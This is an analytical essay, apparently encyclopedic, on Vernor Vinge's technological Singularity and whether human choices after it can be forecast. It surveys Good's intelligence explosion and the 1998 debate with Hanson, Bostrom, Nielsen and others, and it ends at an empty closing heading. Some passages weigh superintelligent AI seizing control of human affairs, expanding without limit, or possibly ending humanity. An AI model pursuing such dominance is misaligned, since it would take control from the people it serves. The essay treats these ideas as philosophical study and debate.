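# The Singularity and the claim that future human choices cannot be known

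## Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates minds smarter than human beings, either machines or people with enhanced brains. Vernor Vinge, an American science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea its name in the early 1980s. He claimed that people who live before that point cannot know what life after it will be like, because smarter minds will shape events and nobody now alive can follow their thinking. If he is right, forecasts of what people will choose and value become useless beyond a certain date, which Vinge expected many of his readers to live to see. Vinge moved between different versions of the claim, some close to obvious and others hard to believe.

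### A story nobody could write

The claim grew out of a problem in fiction. In 1962 Vinge, then a high-school senior, planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls describing the plot to a younger sister, who thought it dull except for the part about a chimpanzee. So Vinge wrote about the chimpanzee first, in "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* printed in March 1966. In the story, Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind, flees an underground base with a typewriter and a few favorite books. Norman is easy to understand because enhancement has raised his intelligence only to about the reader's level. He is frightened, he wants to be as brave as the heroes he reads about, and his memory searches tend to turn up too many irrelevant facts.

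Vinge meant to write the "important story" afterwards, the one with a human hero, but John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned it down. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang quotes Campbell's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Accounts differ on whether Campbell was rejecting a finished story or only a proposal for a sequel.

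Chiang thinks the difficulty is real, and the history of the genre supports this view. In J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), by most accounts the first novel about superhuman intelligence, the gifted boy dies before he can do much. Edmond Hamilton and John Taine got rid of their geniuses before any plan of conquest could begin. The superhumans of Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) mostly hide, and finally choose to die rather than fight the whole world. These plots kept readers from seeing a superhuman mind make many decisions. The evidence applies only partly to forecasting, because a novelist must supply a character's exact words and acts, while a forecaster can often manage with much less.

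In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's view silly. He argues that Campbell printed stories of space travel decades before anyone went to space, and that people can study what a dog perceives without knowing how it feels to be a dog. Writers could treat a superhuman the same way, by stating its senses and abilities and reasoning from there. This seems right as far as it goes, but most of Harris's examples stay inside the human range, such as a man whose operation makes him learn languages quickly, or a genetically selected elite with better looks and more discipline, which is why Harris finds them easy to imagine. Campbell's objection concerned a mind outside that range, and a list of such a character's abilities doesn't determine what it would decide to do with them.

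### From *Omni* to *Wired*

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he explained the idea with two thought experiments. Mark Twain, if brought into the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, but no one could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge said that past inventions had unexpected consequences, but that people could understand them once they arrived. After the creation of superhuman intelligence, people would be as unable to understand the world as the goldfish is to understand ours.

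Vinge followed with a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the key passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge compared the coming transition to the center of a black hole and wrote that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He added that writers who set a story more than a century ahead need a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

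Vinge tried another device in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose main characters spend the crucial years in stasis and emerge to find the cities empty and everyone gone. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, describes how they piece together the last records, in which innovations that once took years take months and then days, until the records stop. The characters define the Singularity as a place where extrapolation breaks down and where the new models one would need are "beyond our intelligence". *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (Ramshackle Vampire, 2012) recounts that one group of slightly enhanced people learns to distill antimatter from the sun and builds a time machine, and that two years later a slightly smarter group finds these projects boring. This detail bears directly on choices, because what the smarter people want is more puzzling than the technology.

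Vinge (1993) stated the claim most fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. He named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge argued that humans can test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection, which tests them by letting animals live or die. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. He therefore defined the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a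 new reality rules".

According to the paper, science fiction writers felt this early. They used to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Vinge wrote that he could offer only analogies for the weeks or days after the event, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. In the NASA text, he described "a throwing away of all the previous rules". In *Technological Singularity*, the version published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, he wrote "all the human rules" instead (Vinge, 1993).

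Yet the same paper makes many forecasts about the time before and after the Singularity. Before it, Vinge expected technological unemployment to rise and ideas to spread ever faster. He was also sure that governments could not stop the process, even if all of them deeply feared it, because each advance in automation brings such a large military, economic and even artistic advantage that somebody will always pursue it. This is a confident prediction about human choices, and without it the Singularity would be much less certain to arrive. After the Singularity, he expected still faster progress, minds that communicate far faster than speech allows, and plenty of work for automatons of about human intelligence. He considered human extinction possible. He also thought that people could set the starting conditions, as small things set off an avalanche, though he doubted that anyone would know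 the right ones. These forecasts suggest he believed that some things about the period after the Singularity could be known.

Vinge made his boldest claim two years later, in *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview that Elon University's archive of early internet predictions dates to January 1995. Kevin Kelly asked him what a singularity meant for culture. Vinge answered that machines smarter than any human would soon follow machines as smart as humans, that this would end the human era, and that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, this is strong unknowability, the claim that nothing useful can be known about life after the Singularity. In the same interview, Vinge said that, given a round-trip ticket through time, he would go fifty years ahead and return with good, possibly even profitable, information, whether or not the Singularity had happened by then.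 Perhaps he meant only that he would learn whether it had happened, but a visitor who understood as little as a goldfish would not learn even that.

Vinge conceded some points to critics in a 1998 debate but still held his position in 2008. In a conversation that year, which David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

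### Von Neumann, Good and the three schools

Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in this connection before Vinge, in a 1958 tribute to his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. To von Neumann, these seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge quotes the passage and remarks that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

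The idea of a superhuman intellect came from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge also quotes. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought somebody would probably build one within the twentieth century. The passage doesn't discuss unknowability, and Good expected that people could learn from the machine at least how to control it. Vinge objected that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans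 are the tools of rabbits.

By the 2000s people used "Singularity" for all these ideas. The philosopher Max More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, calls the Singularity "really several concepts". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
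| Event horizon | Technology will improve on human intelligence and bring a future that differs in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

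Yudkowsky notes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Kurzweil's predictions are the clearest example of this conflict. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he expects an AI able to do everything any human can do by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence through a merger with machines by 2045. The 2045 prediction is for sixteen years after human-level AI. To make it, Kurzweil has to extend a trend from decades when human engineers did the designing into years when superhuman minds do it. The pace of progress in those years depends on what those minds discover and whether they care to build more computers at all. According to the strong event horizon thesis, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the chess computer Deep Blue, nobody of merely human intelligence can know either thing. Anyone who accepts that thesis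 has to reject the 2045 prediction, even if the 2029 prediction is sound.

The strong intelligence explosion thesis also conflicts with Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable, because it predicts that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves quickly.

Weaker versions of Kurzweil's and Vinge's claims are compatible. The quantity of intelligence in the world may follow a curve while the uses that minds make of it do not. Human choices would still not be predictable from the curve, since they are among those uses. Vinge used trends only for the period before the Singularity. He based his dates for it on the growth of computer hardware, but in his notes for a 2005 lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), he warned programmers against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and advised them to work out a range of scenarios.

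### Whether the word is literal

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops giving a usable value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Whether technology could have one depends on the kind of growth. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/2), with t in years. This number gets very large but is finite at every date, so it has no singularity. A quantity that grows hyperbolically, as 1/(T − t), does have one because it becomes infinite at date T.

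In a simple model of self-improving machines, speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose that machines do the design work, that each doubling of their speed takes the same amount of thinking, and that the first doubling takes two years. The second doubling then takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, so the model predicts infinitely many doublings in that time. Physical limits would stop the process long before then. When an equation in physics gives an infinite answer, physicists usually conclude that the equation no longer applies there, and they look for a better theory.

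A literal singularity probably never occurs, and Vinge did not mean one. He wrote in his 2005 notes that the Singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He took from mathematics the idea that the rules change profoundly, and from physics the idea that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier advances were. That comparative wording is close to mild unknowability, the claim that this future is harder to understand than past futures were, in kind and not only in degree.

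If "singularity" is a metaphor, it cannot support the argument. Comparing the future to a black hole suggests a boundary we cannot see past, but it does not show that human history has one. The comparison even allows for some knowledge. Astronomers can measure a black hole's mass and spin from outside, and Vinge told Lightspeed that a black hole gives out "only a few types of information". The metaphor does affect behavior. Brand observed in 1999 that people had begun to treat events some decades away as unknowable rather than merely unknown, and that under such conditions haste is mistaken for a virtue.

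### The argument in steps

Without the metaphor, the reasoning in Vinge's texts comes to something like this:

1. Technology will create minds smarter than any human being.
2. Those minds will soon make the discoveries and decisions that matter most to how the world goes.
3. To know what a mind will discover or decide, one must be about as smart as that mind.
4. Nobody who lives before the Singularity is that smart.
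5. So nobody who lives before the Singularity can know how the world will go after it.

Another argument reaches a similar conclusion without any smarter minds. It rests on speed:

1. Technology changes the conditions of human life at an ever higher rate.
2. People forecast human affairs with models that they learned under earlier conditions.
3. Those models hold only while conditions stay fairly close to the earlier ones.
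4. At some date conditions will change so much, within the span of an ordinary forecast, that the models fail.
5. So nobody can forecast human affairs beyond that date.

Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, argued only from the speed of change. So did the novelist Marc Stiegler, who in a 1989 *Analog* story credited Vinge with the idea that change would become too fast for people to keep up with, but left out smarter-than-human minds. In a 2001 remark quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, Vinge said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", since for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than human. In 1993 he had called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it, progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Vinge also expected rapid change,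 but as a result of the smarter minds.

The two arguments support different conclusions. If change is very fast but of an ordinary kind, people could not have predicted it, but somebody can explain it to them afterwards, as with Mark Twain. Forecasters could also forecast less far ahead and revise their models more often. If nobody can follow the reasoning of those in charge, working harder at forecasting does not help, and the only remedy is for people to become smarter.

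Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster, perhaps a million times faster. A person could have had each of its thoughts, so a patient human reader could in principle work through the record, but speed is again the problem, because the reader would finish far too late for it to be of use. A strongly superhuman mind differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed only the weak sort. The stronger forms of his claim depend on strong superhumanity, which he admitted in 1993 was hard to describe precisely.

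Most of the dispute over Vinge's argument concerns step 3, the premise that only an equal can know what a mind will decide. How plausible that premise is depends heavily on what "know" means.

### Four meanings of "unknowable"

In its weakest sense, "unknowable" means that nobody can predict the exact outcome. The next throw of a die and next month's weather in a given town are both unknowable in this sense, but people plan around them without much trouble because they know the odds.

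A stronger meaning is that the future is unpredictable even in probabilities, so a forecaster cannot say that one outcome is likelier than another and does no better than a naive guess. Strong unknowability, as in the *Wired* interview, requires this or something close to it, but Step 3 does not obviously establish it. One plausibly must match a mind to reproduce its every decision, but it is much less plausible that one must match it to say that some decisions are likelier than others.

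"Unknowable" may also mean incomprehensible, which can apply after the event as well as before. A visitor from the past could see the new world, hear a patient explanation and still not understand it. Vinge's example is the goldfish, and the *Omni* column makes a claim of this kind when it describes a world far beyond our understanding. Either comprehension or prediction is possible without the other. Mark Twain could not have predicted the internet but would soon have understood it. A dog does not know what an office is, yet it may wait at the door at six o'clock because its owner always comes home then.

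Finally, a life may be impossible to imagine from the inside. Someone could describe a creature's behavior, and perhaps even forecast it, without being able to think its thoughts or feel what it feels. Campbell's note is about this problem, at least on the natural reading, because a story with a superhuman hero has to show the hero thinking. Harris's reply about dogs doesn't solve it, since knowing which sounds a dog can hear is useful but doesn't enable anyone to write from a dog's point of view.

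Vinge's wording shifts among all four failures. His "opaque wall" describes writers' inability to extrapolate or imagine the future, while the models he says "must be discarded" are tools for prediction. None of these failures implies all the others, so evidence for one, such as a century of evasive novels, should not count as evidence for the rest.

### Whose choices

Vinge's argument is about what will happen in the world. Drawing a conclusion about human choices from it requires a further step, because "human" could refer to several kinds of decision-maker.

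Some people with unaltered brains may live alongside smarter minds, as Vinge expected. In his most hopeful scenario, these "stay-behinds" are treated kindly and perhaps even appear to be "masters of godlike slaves". Step 3 does not apply to them directly, since a forecaster is about as smart as they are and shares most of their desires. But the forecaster does not know which options the smarter minds will leave open to them or what they will come to believe. Their choices are unknowable only to the extent that they depend on those things. Hungry people will presumably behave much the same in front of food, but whether people still work, marry or vote might depend a great deal on what the smarter minds have arranged.

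Whether the future of altered people, who began as ordinary humans and enlarged their minds, is unknowable depends on who is asking. Vinge told Lightspeed that a world of amplified people would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me" but not to the people taking part. A friend in robotics had told him that the future is intelligible to anyone riding the curve of rising intelligence, and that he intended to ride it. If he is right, people at each stage understand the next one or two well enough, and only the distant stages are unintelligible to those at the start. That doesn't help someone in the present who wants to know what people at the later stages will value.

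Vinge's argument applies most directly to successor minds, machines that were never human. But it is hard to call their decisions human choices, except in the sense that people set the starting conditions.

### Enlarged, copied and merged minds

Even if we could know what altered people would choose, they might feel little connection to who they were before. Vinge raised this problem in 1993 while discussing immortality. He wrote that a mind that stays at the same capacity cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To go on living it has to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self once it had grown enough and looked back.

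In the interview with Kelly, Vinge said that a being a million or a billion times larger than a present-day person would resemble that person about as much as the person resembles the fertilized egg he or she grew from. Kelly objected that this sounded like birth rather than death. Vinge agreed, but added that it was still the end of Kevin Kelly. He compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye, which turns the water in a bathtub quite blue and is still visible in a swimming pool. By the end, the essence is like a thimble of dye in the Atlantic. He concluded that such radical optimism raises the most fundamental questions about "consciousness, identity, and desire".

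People usually predict what someone will choose from what that person wants now, assuming those wants will stay much the same. Growth on the scale Vinge described removes that assumption, though whether it must is open to dispute. A five-year-old also grows into somebody with very different wants, and Vinge allowed that most adults feel they are the same person as the child they were and share an interest with that child. He thought the zygote was a better comparison for what was coming. He believed he understood his own zygote as well as it had ever understood itself, and that it would not understand him very well.

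Vinge expected strongly superhuman beings to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and he asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and a self can grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Suppose a voter makes a thousand copies of herself the night before an election and merges with a neighbor the morning after. The result is hard to forecast partly because nobody has said how many voters there are, or whether the merged person has voted once, twice or a thousand times. More intelligence would not settle these questions, because someone would have to decide what "a voter" means, and people today cannot know what they will decide.

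Vinge thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", since that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that can tell each other very little. This would be a deep and lasting value change, affecting moral categories as well as the judgments made with them. But he also made some fairly hopeful guesses about what minds after the Singularity would value. He thought some notions of ethics would still apply, and saw glimmerings of them in Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells people to treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them, and in possible rules for distinguishing one self from another by how much information passes between them. Much of what people value, he wrote, "knowledge, memory, thought", need never be lost.

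## The 1998 debate between Vinge and his critics

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to examine any single point properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists them all, including I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen people, including Hanson, sent comments, and Vinge replied to each of them. From September 6 to 20, Vinge, the commenters and anyone else who wished to join then argued on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Eight of the comments reappeared in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

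Vinge's earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. Vinge remarked in his reply that his critics in the 1998 debate objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "the singularity" meant different things to different authors, and sometimes to the same author at different times. He distinguished three claims. Verticality is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that somebody will create superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom was not at all sure that the third would hold even if the first two did.

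The logic of this seems right. Speed alone doesn't make a thing unpredictable, since engineers know where a spacecraft will be next year. To infer Unpredictability from superior intelligence, Vinge needs his further premise that only an equal can know what a mind will decide. Bostrom also stressed that Unpredictability is a strong claim. It means that nobody can obtain knowledge of the world after the Singularity, not just that we have little of it now, and it would make planning for that world pointless.

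Bostrom offered two predictions as counterexamples. The first was that a superintelligence would colonize space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The second was that if several independent agents competed, people could predict some of their behavior from economic rationality. Both depend on assumptions about what these minds want. Extra matter and energy would help with a wide range of goals, but a mind with modest goals might not expand. The second prediction also applies only if there are several agents, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one. Still, Unpredictability rules out even conditional forecasts of this kind. Bostrom also thought that people who knew which values a superintelligence had received from its makers might predict a good deal more.

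### Goldfish, computers and insects

Hanson objected to Vinge's goldfish comparison, which works only if minds stand on a single ladder of intelligence and none of them can understand another well above it. Hanson thought that understanding depends mainly on whether a mind can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they keep learning new concepts. Hanson's example was quantum computing, about which researchers had learned a great deal in just a few years of serious work.

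He accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody had yet developed. But he saw little reason to think people could not develop them or follow an explanation. Groups of people already understand things and manage systems that are too complex for any one member.

Damien Sullivan, another commenter, extended this argument by suggesting that people can act as universal Turing machines, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one roughly as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. Sullivan thought that only a gap like the one between a computer and a wristwatch would count as a qualitative difference, and he had seen no evidence of such a gap between superhuman minds and ours.

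"Enough time and memory" is a large allowance, though, because a person would need about 2,700 years to work through one day's thinking by a mind that runs a million times faster. *Re: The Singularity* (July 1998), a contribution to an earlier discussion, accepts this delay and doesn't treat it as a problem. It compares the situation to an old processor trying to break the codes of a much newer one that changes its keys every day. The old machine's detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time it was complete, but it would still count as understanding.

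Hanson's argument works well against the claim that a superhuman world would be incomprehensible. It is weaker against the claim that nobody can predict that world, because people usually learn a new concept from a teacher or from long experience of the thing itself. Mark Twain would soon have understood the internet if someone had explained it to him, but nobody in his lifetime could have done so. A forecaster living before the Singularity also has no teacher and no superhuman world to observe. Hanson's weakest evidence was CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, which he cited as a fairly smart example of machines that can understand whatever people explain to them. Storing a statement and drawing inferences from it is a limited kind of understanding, and Vinge could have granted that people would understand superhuman minds in that way.

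Hal Finney, a programmer whom Hanson had invited, addressed on the list the comparison sometimes made that we will understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. He argued that insects probably have no understanding at all, so the comparison should use their instincts, which embody a model of the world. That model can predict people correctly in its own simple terms. A butterfly treats any large animal as a threat, and it is right about people, since some do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived around people without knowing anything about human society. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict the few kinds of posthuman behavior that matter most to them, even if the rest of a posthuman's mental life was far beyond their understanding.

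This analogy is more useful than Vinge's because it separates prediction from comprehension. But natural selection fitted the butterfly's instincts to large animals over millions of years, as the butterflies that guessed wrong died. Human instincts have not been shaped this way by superhuman minds. Such instincts also fail when people do something new, such as putting out poison that smells like food. An ant species can recover from losing many members to such mistakes, so a model good enough for the species could still be poor for any particular ant.

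### Unequal probabilities

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He considered a future predictable to some degree whenever people do not assign equal probabilities to all the possibilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain who would win, but a well-informed person could give Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions of this kind about a world with superhuman machines, even if their predictions became much less reliable.

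His definition also shows a difficulty with strong unknowability. Suppose someone who claims to know nothing about the future assigns a probability of one half to people still voting and one half to people not voting. If he then splits the second possibility into "machines decide instead" and "nobody cares to vote", and treats all three equally, the probability that people still vote falls to one third, although he has learned nothing. So there is no neutral way to assign equal probabilities, and anyone who defends a particular division is already making a forecast.

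A defender of Vinge could answer that people can't even list the possibilities. The July contributor to *Re: The Singularity* thought this was the real worry, since nobody in 1798 could predict how 1898 would turn out either. But the contributor found it less worrying than Vinge did, and pointed out that Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of bodies in the hope of later revival. A forecaster can also set aside some probability for "something nobody has thought of". If that probability is large, the forecast will be vague, but it may still rule some things out.

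Nielsen looked for such exclusions in physics and computer science. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signals are very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and they used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. This example suggests that people can discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen's example from computing was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which one receives a short description of an enormous logic circuit and has to work out its output. Theorists have proved that no ordinary deterministic computer can solve it efficiently, however clever its designer. (Nielsen said that the proof covered quantum computers too, which went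 beyond what anyone had proved in 1998.)

Vinge could accept all these limits and still hold to Unpredictability, since Bostrom's definition makes an exception for physics. The limits also leave open whether people will still marry or hold elections. Nielsen conceded that such limits were "arguably not so interesting". He was not sure whether one could say much about social, political and economic institutions, because the twentieth century had shown how hard it is to forecast them even within existing societies.

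### Forecasts of conduct

Nielsen defined a Dominant AI as one that seizes control of every area in which people think their own dominance important. He doubted that superintelligence must lead to this, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant form of life on Earth because they mostly want different things. If superhuman machines wanted something that people don't compete for, human choices in the areas they left alone would remain as predictable as before.

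Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, thought that most of humanity would not take part in the Singularity, and that the few who did would have to protect their physical needs against everyone else's outrage, since "envy is eternal". Vinge replied that the new beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. Both could be right. People may well feel envy whatever happens, but whether they can act on it depends on what the new beings have built.

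The Australian writer Damien Broderick suspected that perhaps no lesson of history would guide people's conduct after the middle of the twenty-first century, except game theory and the laws of physics. Yet he expected theft to become pointless once people could make whatever they liked in a "matter-compiler". He also thought that if people stopped aging, some would waste the extra time, some would take their own lives, and many would enjoy following the progress of science as spectators. In these forecasts, people's circumstances change but their motives stay the same. That is a sensible way to reason about people whose minds don't change, though even then the prediction about theft holds only for those who steal because they want the goods.

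Max More expected present institutions to keep some of their influence. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Computers had been common in business for decades before companies reorganized enough to show much gain in productivity. He therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is good for the early years but weakens as machines do more of the work themselves.

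Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the fullest argument on the other side. He wrote that people project their default assumptions onto the future, and that those assumptions ultimately rest on evolution, human-scale physics and game theory among mortals, none of which would survive the Singularity. So when asked what life would be like afterward, he answered "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question. He gave little support for discarding game theory, because at this point he only asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent. If all three remain, much of game theory should still apply.

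Yudkowsky also predicted that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it, although he allowed that he could be badly wrong if morality is arbitrary. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently intelligent being to drop its original purposes for a worthier goal. They disagreed about how intelligence affects values, which is what anyone forecasting values would most need to know, and the debate did not settle the question.

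### Whose horizon

Several commenters preferred to speak of a horizon. Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the evolution of technology, pointed out that every prediction is made by a particular observer, about particular quantities, over a particular period. Calling the future "unpredictable" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies all three. Chislenko thought that most people had already lost track of where technology was going, so for them the Singularity had arrived, while research organizations might build steadily better models of the whole system. He proposed the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands.

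A prediction horizon can also exist without any superior minds. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and another of the commenters, gives an example in *Models of Technological Singularity* (2013). In an economic model by Hamacher, supply and demand adjust to each other step by step, and for some settings small errors in a forecaster's initial data grow exponentially. If an error doubles every h years, a starting error d₀ becomes d(t) = d₀ · 2^(t/h) after t years. The forecast becomes worthless when the error reaches some size D, which happens at T = h · log₂(D/d₀). If h is one year and D is a thousand times d₀, the horizon is about ten years, and measuring ten times more accurately adds only another 3.3 years. Part of our ignorance of future societies may come from errors that grow this way, in which case a superhuman forecaster would do better than we can, but perhaps not by much.

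On September 19 Vinge agreed that people who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, whereas human minds had been flexible enough to accommodate earlier technological horizons. He also repeated his doubt that the person who reached the other side would be the same one who had set out.

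Chislenko's point limits Vinge's claim to present-day observers without refuting it.

### A word that ends inquiry

Sandberg worried about the effect of calling the Singularity "unknowable". According to Broderick's comment, Sandberg had distinguished three kinds of singularity: a Transcension, in which people become something completely different and unknowable; an Inflexion Point, at which progress starts to slow; and a Wall, or Prediction Horizon, after which events get too weird to follow. Sandberg called the first the most dangerous, because many discussions of it end with the claim that nobody can predict anything, much as religious believers appeal to the will of God. Hanson repeated the warning, saying that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyze the world after the Singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

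If the claim that the future is unknowable has discouraged capable people from trying to forecast it, the shortage of good forecasts is weak evidence that forecasting is impossible. But the discouragement is not evidence against the claim, since a claim can discourage inquiry and still be true.

In his own comment, Sandberg asked whether new technology spreads quickly enough to stop some groups from leaving others far behind, a question that evidence could help answer. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost all its owners were rich. By 1998, a sizable share of the population had one, and it was no longer a status symbol. Examples like this can't establish how superhuman intelligence would spread, but they provide some evidence about whether ordinary people would have access to it, which would affect many of their later choices.

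### Vinge's reply

Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of another few years of technical progress, and its existence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this mild unknowability "still very credible".

Vinge conceded more about the goldfish comparison. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. "I certainly do not have any killer argument to counter this," Vinge wrote. He offered some considerations against it but admitted, with an apology, that several relied on the assumption that superhuman minds would resemble distributed systems, in which linked computers share a task. Intuitively, he still favored the strong version. His intuition deserves some weight because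 he had thought about the subject for so long, but not a great deal. He warned that thinkers who deny their own bias are deceiving themselves, and he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need.

Vinge said that over the previous five or ten years he had also found a "more level-headed view of superhumanity" increasingly plausible. In people, the self-aware part is probably a small part of what goes on in the mind. A superhuman might be built the same way, with enormous unconscious processing beneath a conscious part that is no deeper than a human being. It would seem a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge borrowed here from Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of many simpler agents.

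In a post to the list on September 16, Vinge named two things that had impressed him since 1993, both fitting this change of mind. One was the development of fine-grained distributed systems. The other was "Metaman", the idea of Gregory Stock, one of Hanson's invitees, that humanity and its machines together form a single superorganism. Vinge expected this version of the Singularity to arrive gently. A listener at a 1982 conference had told him that it happened centuries ago, and Sullivan said something similar on the list. In a 1997 interview, More had also questioned Vinge about the jump from human-level machines to superhuman ones.

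The level-headed view makes superhuman minds easier to understand, but not equally easy to predict. If a president had an uncannily good staff, citizens could grasp the president's aims and could probably follow an explanation of each decision afterwards, but they could not say in advance what the staff would discover or recommend.

Vinge conceded to Nielsen that some clear goals are unattainable for any mind, although he had once suggested that after the Singularity people could attain any measurable goal they could state. Hanson had asked him to rebuke his fans, but Vinge instead said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

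Vinge attached as an example a 1996 essay that he called one "possible flavor of unknowability". In it he wrote that people fear superhuman minds because they reason from how humans treat animals. He preferred to reason from bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria of very different kinds exchange genes, so the losers of a contest often contribute to later solutions. Corporations merge and split, and a failed company's knowledge can pass to others. If superhuman minds competed like this, their world need not be cruel, though few selves in it would last. This forecast is attractive, but the animal analogy leads to the opposite one, and Vinge gave no strong reason to prefer his own.

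### Hanson's verdict

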